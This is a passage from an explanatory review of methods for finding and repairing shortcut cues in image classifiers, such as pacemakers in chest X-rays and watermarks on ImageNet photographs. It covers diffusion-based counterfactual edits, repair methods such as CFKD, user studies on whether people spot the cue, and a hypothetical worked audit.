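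| Random crops, rotations and colour changes | 0.088 | 0.263 | 0.655 |
| Copies with the view changed | 0.085 | 0.101 | 0.115 |

The fall from 0.593 to 0.115 is large, but the 0.593 figure is uncertain. Its standard deviation across five training runs was 0.197, and the first experiment gave 0.47 for the same strength of link.

A classifier could also lower its change rate by learning to ignore the generator's artefacts. Xing and colleagues tried to prevent this by using one version of RadCF to make the training images and another to run the audit, but the two versions are closely related and may leave similar artefacts. Retraining helped less on real images. At the strongest link, the AUROC rose only from 0.703 to 0.712, and the gap in AUROC between the two views narrowed only from 0.084 to 0.071. The retrained classifier clearly reacts less to view edits, but that isn't yet strong evidence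 that it diagnoses real patients better.

The edits depend on causal assumptions. RadCF treats an X-ray as the product of four recorded variables (view, sex, age and fluid) and a noise variable that stands for everything else about the patient. It infers the noise from the original image, changes the view, and regenerates the image with the same noise. The result shows the same patient from the other side only if no unrecorded factor influences both the view and the image, and the noise is independent of the recorded variables.

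Both assumptions are doubtful. Very ill patients are more likely to be imaged lying down, so if general frailty is not recorded, the generator may treat signs of frailty as part of the view. Xing and colleagues accept that real data probably violate the first assumption and that it cannot be tested with images and labels alone. They tested the second on the version of RadCF that made the training images, and a linear classifier could recover the view from the noise with an AUROC of 0.967; it would be 0.5 if the noise were independent of the view. They therefore describe the edits as counterfactuals relative to the fitted model, not as what another X-ray of that patient would have shown.

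### Repair as evidence

Repairing a classifier by retraining it on edits can provide evidence from real images, as it did in the tests of disentangled autoencoders.

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, developed a repair method that works without anyone naming the shortcut. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses SCE to make target-class edits and asks a teacher whether the true class has changed:

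1. SCE edits an X-ray from "heart disease" towards "no heart disease" until the classifier's prediction flips.
2. The teacher, ideally a radiologist, compares the two images. If the heart has shrunk to a normal size, the teacher accepts the new label.
3. If only the pacemaker has disappeared, the teacher rejects the new label, because the patient is still ill.
4. The rejected image joins the training data with its original label, "heart disease".
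5. The classifier trains on the enlarged dataset, which now contains more ill patients without pacemakers.

The teacher has to know what heart disease looks like but doesn't need to suspect that the classifier relies on pacemakers. The method can also work when every ill patient in the training data has a pacemaker, because the edits supply the missing examples of ill patients without one.

Ordinary validation images contain the same shortcut as the training images, so accuracy on them can't show whether the repair worked. Bender and colleagues measure feedback accuracy, the share of edits for which the teacher accepts the new label. If the teacher accepts 30 of 100 edits before training and 80 of 100 afterwards, the classifier's decisions have moved closer to the teacher's. However, a teacher would also reject adversarial edits, so feedback accuracy could rise because the classifier has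 become more robust, even if it still uses the shortcut. Accuracy on real images where the shortcut doesn't predict the class is better evidence.

### Five repair methods compared

Delzer and Bender made that comparison in April 2026. They planted shortcuts in four datasets. The shortcut was background brightness for classifying squares by their brightness, a watermark's opacity for detecting smiles, gender for detecting blond hair, and the hospital's staining colours for detecting tumour tissue. In the symmetric version of each dataset, 98% of one class had the shortcut and 98% of the other did not. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut was rare in one class and appeared in half of the other. Each dataset had only 800 training images, including 8 for each rare combination of class and shortcut. A fifth dataset, of rat ovarian follicles, had a natural shortcut because more mature follicles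 were usually larger.

CFKD was compared with four other methods. DFR retrains the last layer of the network on equal numbers of images from each combination of class and shortcut. Group DRO gives more weight to combinations with high error. P-ClArC finds a direction in the network's internal features that represents the shortcut and removes it, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to that direction. All four need labels that show which images contain the shortcut, and the results below use the true labels.

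The first column of numbers gives the percent accuracy on test images before repair, averaged over the four combinations. The other columns give the percentage points each method added.

| Dataset | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | +1.0 | +10.2 | +27.5 | +28.5 | +43.4 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | +5.8 | +9.0 | +17.1 | +24.3 | +23.4 |
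| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | +6.2 | +5.0 | +14.6 | +17.4 | +28.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | −1.2 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +21.1 | +27.2 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +6.4 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +11.0 |
| Tumour tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | +7.9 | +17.3 | +16.8 | +26.0 | +23.4 |
| Tumour tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | +6.4 | +5.6 | +6.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
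| Follicles | 72.5 | +10.2 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +7.3 | +11.4 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine cases and second in two. Delzer and Bender attribute this mainly to the new images CFKD adds. The other methods have to learn from the same 8 examples of a rare combination, which the classifier has often already memorised. CFKD also avoids choosing among trained versions by their accuracy on rare combinations, which had only 2 validation images each.

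The comparison gives CFKD some advantages. CFKD's teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which an auditor of a biased dataset wouldn't have. The other methods also had privileged information, the true shortcut labels. DFR works best with images held back from the original training, and here it had none. Both of the comparison's authors also worked on the CFKD paper, so it is not an independent confirmation.

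CFKD failed to repair the classifier on the asymmetric tumour dataset. Average accuracy did not change, and accuracy on the worst combination fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Yet the edits looked plausible, and some mainly changed the staining colours, the planted shortcut. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause of the failure. A failed repair is therefore weak evidence that the edits showed the wrong cue, though a successful one is fairly strong evidence that at least some edits showed the right cue.

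Delzer and Bender also tested SpRAy, a method for finding the shortcut labels automatically. It makes a heat map for every image and groups similar maps, so images classified by the same cue should end up in the same group. SpRAy worked almost perfectly for the squares. In the symmetric smiling dataset, it picked out 30 unsmiling faces as having an opaque watermark, but only 20% of them did. For blond hair, it produced no usable groups. RR-ClArC's accuracy on the symmetric smiling dataset fell from 68.7% to 57.0% when it used SpRAy's labels instead of the true ones.

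SpRAy may have found real shortcuts in some of the cases where it appeared to be wrong. It grouped certain tissue images by a black bar that happened to appear only in images of healthy tissue, and it grouped the hair photographs by background colour. Nobody had planted either correlation. Selecting a small dataset to create one shortcut can accidentally create others, and an audit that reports one of those will look wrong when it is scored against the planted shortcut.

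### Discovery and confirmation

The pacemaker and camera-view experiments only confirm suspected shortcuts, because the experimenters chose the attribute before editing any images. The experiments show that attribute edits can be used to rank classifiers by how much they rely on a known cue.

The smile and gender test comes closer to discovering an unknown shortcut, because the search for a target-class edit uses no information about gender. But the experimenters knew to look for gender in the results. An auditor without that knowledge might have noticed only the smile in the same edits.

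CFKD's repairs are stronger evidence of discovery. Neither the search nor the teacher was given the shortcut, and accuracy improved on real images in which the shortcut was misleading, so the rejected edits very probably contained it. But the repair can work without anyone identifying the cue. With a network as the teacher, the results show that the edits contained the information, but not that a person would have recognised it. The search for the fireboat shortcut returned a specific cue, but the experimenters had planted it using the same dictionary as the search.

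To test discovery directly, researchers would show the edits to people who don't know the planted shortcut and ask them to name it. Some of the classifiers should have no planted shortcut, so that false alarms count against the method. Adebayo and colleagues ran a test of this kind on heat maps, and the heat maps failed.

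## From an edited image to a finding about the classifier

When an auditor examines a classifier that a hospital already uses, nobody knows in advance which features it relies on. Suppose an edit changes the prediction for an X-ray from "heart disease" to "no heart disease", and the pacemaker disappears. The auditor doesn't know whether the pacemaker's disappearance changed the prediction. The edited image suggests that hypothesis, but several other explanations fit equally well.

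### Rival explanations of a flip

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier uses the pacemaker | Removing only the pacemaker flips the prediction | The prediction hardly moves when only the pacemaker disappears |
| The classifier uses something else that changed, such as heart size | Shrinking only the heart flips the prediction | Shrinking only the heart has little effect |
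| The flip is adversarial | A retrained copy of the classifier keeps its old prediction | Real X-rays with the same visible difference also get different predictions |
| The generator removed the pacemaker because healthy patients rarely have one | The pacemaker also disappears in edits for a classifier that ignores pacemakers | The pacemaker disappears only in edits for the audited classifier |

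More than one of these can be true. If the generator removes pacemakers whichever classifier guides it, the edit is weak evidence that the audited classifier relies on them, but the classifier may still do so. Only a test that changes the pacemaker alone can show whether it does.

Some of ACE's edits of street scenes are hard to interpret for this reason. They put the colours of traffic lights on buildings to change a driving classifier's prediction between "forward" and "slow down". The classifier may react to such colours wherever they appear, which would be a serious fault, or the coloured patches may contain an adversarial pattern. Jeanneret and colleagues warn that when an edit contains unnatural artefacts, it is unclear whether the new object or the unnaturalness flipped the prediction. Pasting a plain red disc onto the same wall would help distinguish the two explanations, because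 it has no fine pattern.

### A frown in front of a camera

Jeanneret and colleagues tested two of ACE's suggestions on real photographs. They looked through edits for age and smile classifiers, both trained on celebrity faces, and noticed that many edits from "young" to "old" added a frown. They then photographed one person without a frown and then with one, in front of the same scenery, and the prediction changed from "young" to "old". The true label was the same for both photographs, and no generator had altered either one.

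The edits suggested that the smile classifier relied on high cheekbones and red cheeks. Jeanneret and colleagues photographed someone with high cheekbones who was not smiling, and the classifier predicted a smile. Red make-up on the cheeks made the classifier more confident.

The paper calls both experiments successful but doesn't say how many people were photographed in all or whether any attempts failed. The frown test describes a single person, so it shows that a frown can change the prediction but not how often it does. The cheekbone test is weaker because the same person can't be photographed again with lower cheekbones, so something else about that face may have caused the error. The make-up test does compare the same person with and without the cue, but it strengthened a prediction instead of flipping one.

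### Cages, anglers and watermarks

DVCE's appendix reports five suspicious features in edits for ImageNet classifiers. Augustin and colleagues checked each one against the training images.

| Target class | What the edits added | What the training images show |
|---|---|---|
| White shark | Bars of a cage | Many cages that protect divers |
| Tench, a fish | Hands and human faces | Many anglers holding their catch |
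| Granny Smith | Text | Watermarks on some photographs |
| Bee | Flowers | Flowers that are often much larger than the bee |
| Tiger cat | A tiger's face | Some actual tigers, although "tiger" is a separate class |

This check shows that the classifiers could have learned the cues, but not that they did, since a generator trained on the same photographs could also associate sharks with cages. The evidence is strongest for the robust classifier, which needed no helper. The edits for two ordinary classifiers, a Swin Transformer and a ConvNeXt, contained the first three features only in some cases, and the robust helper may have added them in those cases.

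Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, had already found those three features with SVCE, a method that does not use a diffusion model. When they edited a photograph of a coral reef towards "tiger shark", a shark appeared, but when they edited it towards "white shark", only a grid appeared. Since the photograph and the method were the same, the grid must have come from what the classifier had learned about white sharks.

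The apple edits contained something like text, but hardly any Granny Smith training images did, so they suspected watermarks. They inspected the 1,300 training images and found watermarks on 90, 53 of them from the picture agency iStockphoto. When they added a copy of the iStockphoto watermark to the test images, an ordinary ResNet-50's precision for "Granny Smith" (the share of images with this prediction that really show the apple) fell from 90.3% to 53.2%.

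The effect is smaller than it sounds, because the percentages fit a test set with only 30 Granny Smith photographs, in which wrong "Granny Smith" predictions rose from 3 to 22. If the other 999 classes also had 30 photographs each, the watermark added about 19 false "Granny Smith" predictions in 30,000 images. It also lowered overall accuracy from 76.0% to 62.3%, which would be about 4,100 extra errors, or 4 per class, so "Granny Smith" gained more than its share. The contrast is clearer for EfficientNet, a stronger classifier, where the same arithmetic gives 10 new false "Granny Smith" predictions and an average of less than one extra error per class. The watermark is a real cue for "Granny Smith", but it rarely decides the prediction by itself.

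An ordinary program can paste a watermark exactly, so this test avoids any side effects of a generator, as do tests on real photographs. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) call a spurious feature harmful if it triggers a class when the class object is absent. They split a robust classifier's internal features into components, and a person spent about 45 seconds per class looking for components that responded to the wrong object. After a second person checked these, 322 spurious features in 233 ImageNet classes remained.

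Neuhaus and colleagues then searched the web for photographs that contained only the suspected cue. Four ImageNet classifiers predicted "hummingbird" for photographs of bird feeders with no hummingbird, including some with bees on them. This is stronger evidence that a classifier relies on a cue than the cue's presence in the training set. But the researchers used the same components to find the photographs, so the result shows that a feeder can be enough to produce the prediction, but not how often this happens.

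### Why finding nothing proves little

A confirmed flip shows that a cue can matter for the edited image. An audit that finds no shortcut may still have missed one, because the generator may be unable to draw the cue, the mask may exclude it, or the noise depth may be too shallow to change it. When Augustin and colleagues edited a Siamese cat towards "Egyptian cat", the target probability was 0.99 when they started halfway through the noising steps and 0.76 when they started a quarter of the way through. An audit at the shallower setting could miss a shortcut that only a large change would reveal.

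The search may also stop at a different cue, which is why Delzer and Bender want several different edits of each photograph.

Suppose 100 classifiers have a hidden shortcut and 100 do not. An auditor finds the shortcut in 40 of the classifiers that have one and wrongly reports one in 5 of those that don't. A reported shortcut is real in 40 of 45 cases, or 89%. But 60 of the 155 classifiers with no reported shortcut still have one, so a clean result lowers the chance of a shortcut only from 50% to 39%.

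If an audit finds no shortcut, the auditor can retrain a copy of the classifier to use a shortcut similar to the suspected one, then repeat the audit with the same generator, depth and mask. If the repeat audit finds the planted shortcut, the first result is stronger evidence that the original classifier doesn't use a similar one.

### Whether people notice the cue

A good edit helps an audit only if someone recognises the cue in it. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people could detect a faulty classifier using explanations such as heat maps, scores for how much named concepts affect a prediction, and lists of the most influential training images. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Those who had not been warned about shortcuts gave a faulty classifier a median of 4 without an explanation and 3 with each kind of explanation, so the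 explanations raised some doubt but did not lead them to reject it. Among participants who knew about the possible shortcuts, only those shown concept scores rejected the classifier, with a median of 2.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations from classifiers with and without a shortcut, but an auditor usually has only one classifier and doesn't know whether it uses a shortcut.

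Adebayo and colleagues did not test edited images, so their result doesn't directly apply to diffusion edits. Edits may do better because a heat map can only highlight what is already in the photograph, while a target-class edit can add the missing cue, as it did with the cage on the coral reef.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested counterfactual images in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, though they didn't use a diffusion model to make them. They invented two kinds of block-shaped animal that differed in the position of their legs, and made colour an additional cue. Participants judged whether each of five named attributes mattered to the classifier. One group saw edited images, and another saw a grid of 50 unedited images sorted by the classifier's score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

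| | Edited images | Sorted grid |
|---|---|---|
| All five attributes | 84.5 | 80.8 |
| Leg position | 100.0 | 85.9 |
| Colour, a planted cue | 82.3 | 59.2 |
| Background, which did not matter | 79.0 | 95.8 |

The overall difference was not statistically significant. Edits helped people find the colour cue but also led more of them to blame the background. The background had changed only about a tenth as much as the animal's colour, but 12 participants took that change as evidence.

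Diffusion edits could well cause more of these false alarms. Sixt and colleagues produced the edited images by running the classifier itself backwards, so no separate generator could add other changes. Their participants also had a list of attributes to consider, which an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut would not have. There seems to be no published study in which people searched diffusion edits for a shortcut they had not been told about. Participants in DVCE's user study, for example, answered questions only about image quality.

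### A worked audit

In a hypothetical audit, a hospital gives an auditor its heart-disease classifier and X-rays that it did not use for training. The auditor also has a diffusion model trained on X-rays from other hospitals.

For exploration, the auditor takes 200 X-rays that the classifier correctly labels "heart disease", 100 of them with a pacemaker. Edits without a mask flip 180 predictions. A radiologist who doesn't know the predictions compares each edited image with its original and sees no difference in 30 of the 180 pairs, which the auditor sets aside as probably adversarial. Of the other 150 edited images, 125 show a smaller heart, 70 show a missing or faded pacemaker, and 25 show different letters in the corner. Many show more than one of these changes.

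The auditor next checks whether the generator removes pacemakers by itself. Without guidance, the pacemaker disappears from 3 of the 100 X-rays that have one. With guidance from a classifier trained on data in which pacemakers don't predict disease, it disappears from 12. Most of the 70 removals therefore depend on the audited classifier. But the heart often shrinks as well, so the auditor still doesn't know which change flipped the predictions.

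Before testing the pacemaker alone, the auditor writes down the procedure and which comparison will count. The test uses 200 new X-rays of ill patients with pacemakers, all of which the classifier labels correctly. An inpainting model replaces each pacemaker and its wires with tissue, without guidance from the classifier. The radiologist accepts 160 edits in which the pacemaker is gone and the heart looks the same. Each of these X-rays also gets two control edits.

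| Edit | Predictions changed, out of 160 |
|---|---|
| Same region noised and denoised, pacemaker kept | 5 |
| Equally large region repainted on the other side of the chest | 8 |
| Pacemaker removed | 56 |

Removing the pacemaker changes 35% of predictions and repainting the other side changes 5%, a difference of 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 22 to 38). The prediction changes after the removal but not after the repainting for 50 X-rays, and the reverse is true for 2.

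Some accepted edits may still be faulty. A second radiologist rechecks 60 of them and finds 3 in which the heart also changed. This result is compatible with a true fault rate of about 12%. Even if the rate were that high and every faulty edit had changed the prediction, 26% of the valid edits would still have changed it.

The auditor tests the corner letters the same way. Erasing them changes 6 of 160 predictions, and erasing a blank patch changes 7. The auditor also reports this result so that readers know how many cues were tested.

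Finally, the auditor looks for real X-rays that differ in the same way. The hospital has images of 50 patients from shortly before and after they received a pacemaker. The classifier missed the heart disease in 24 of the earlier images, but predicted it in 10 of those patients' later images. For comparison, the auditor uses heart patients who had a different minor chest procedure between two X-rays. The classifier missed the disease in 25 of their earlier images, and predicted it in 2 of those patients' later images. The samples are small, and an operation can also change how a patient lies or breathes, but the results are consistent with those from the edited images and don't depend on a generator.

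The auditor can report that the classifier relies on pacemakers. In the 160 X-rays of ill patients on which the edit worked, removing the pacemaker reversed about a third of the classifier's correct predictions. The other 104 predictions stayed the same, so the classifier evidently uses other cues as well, but the test doesn't show whether heart size is one of them.
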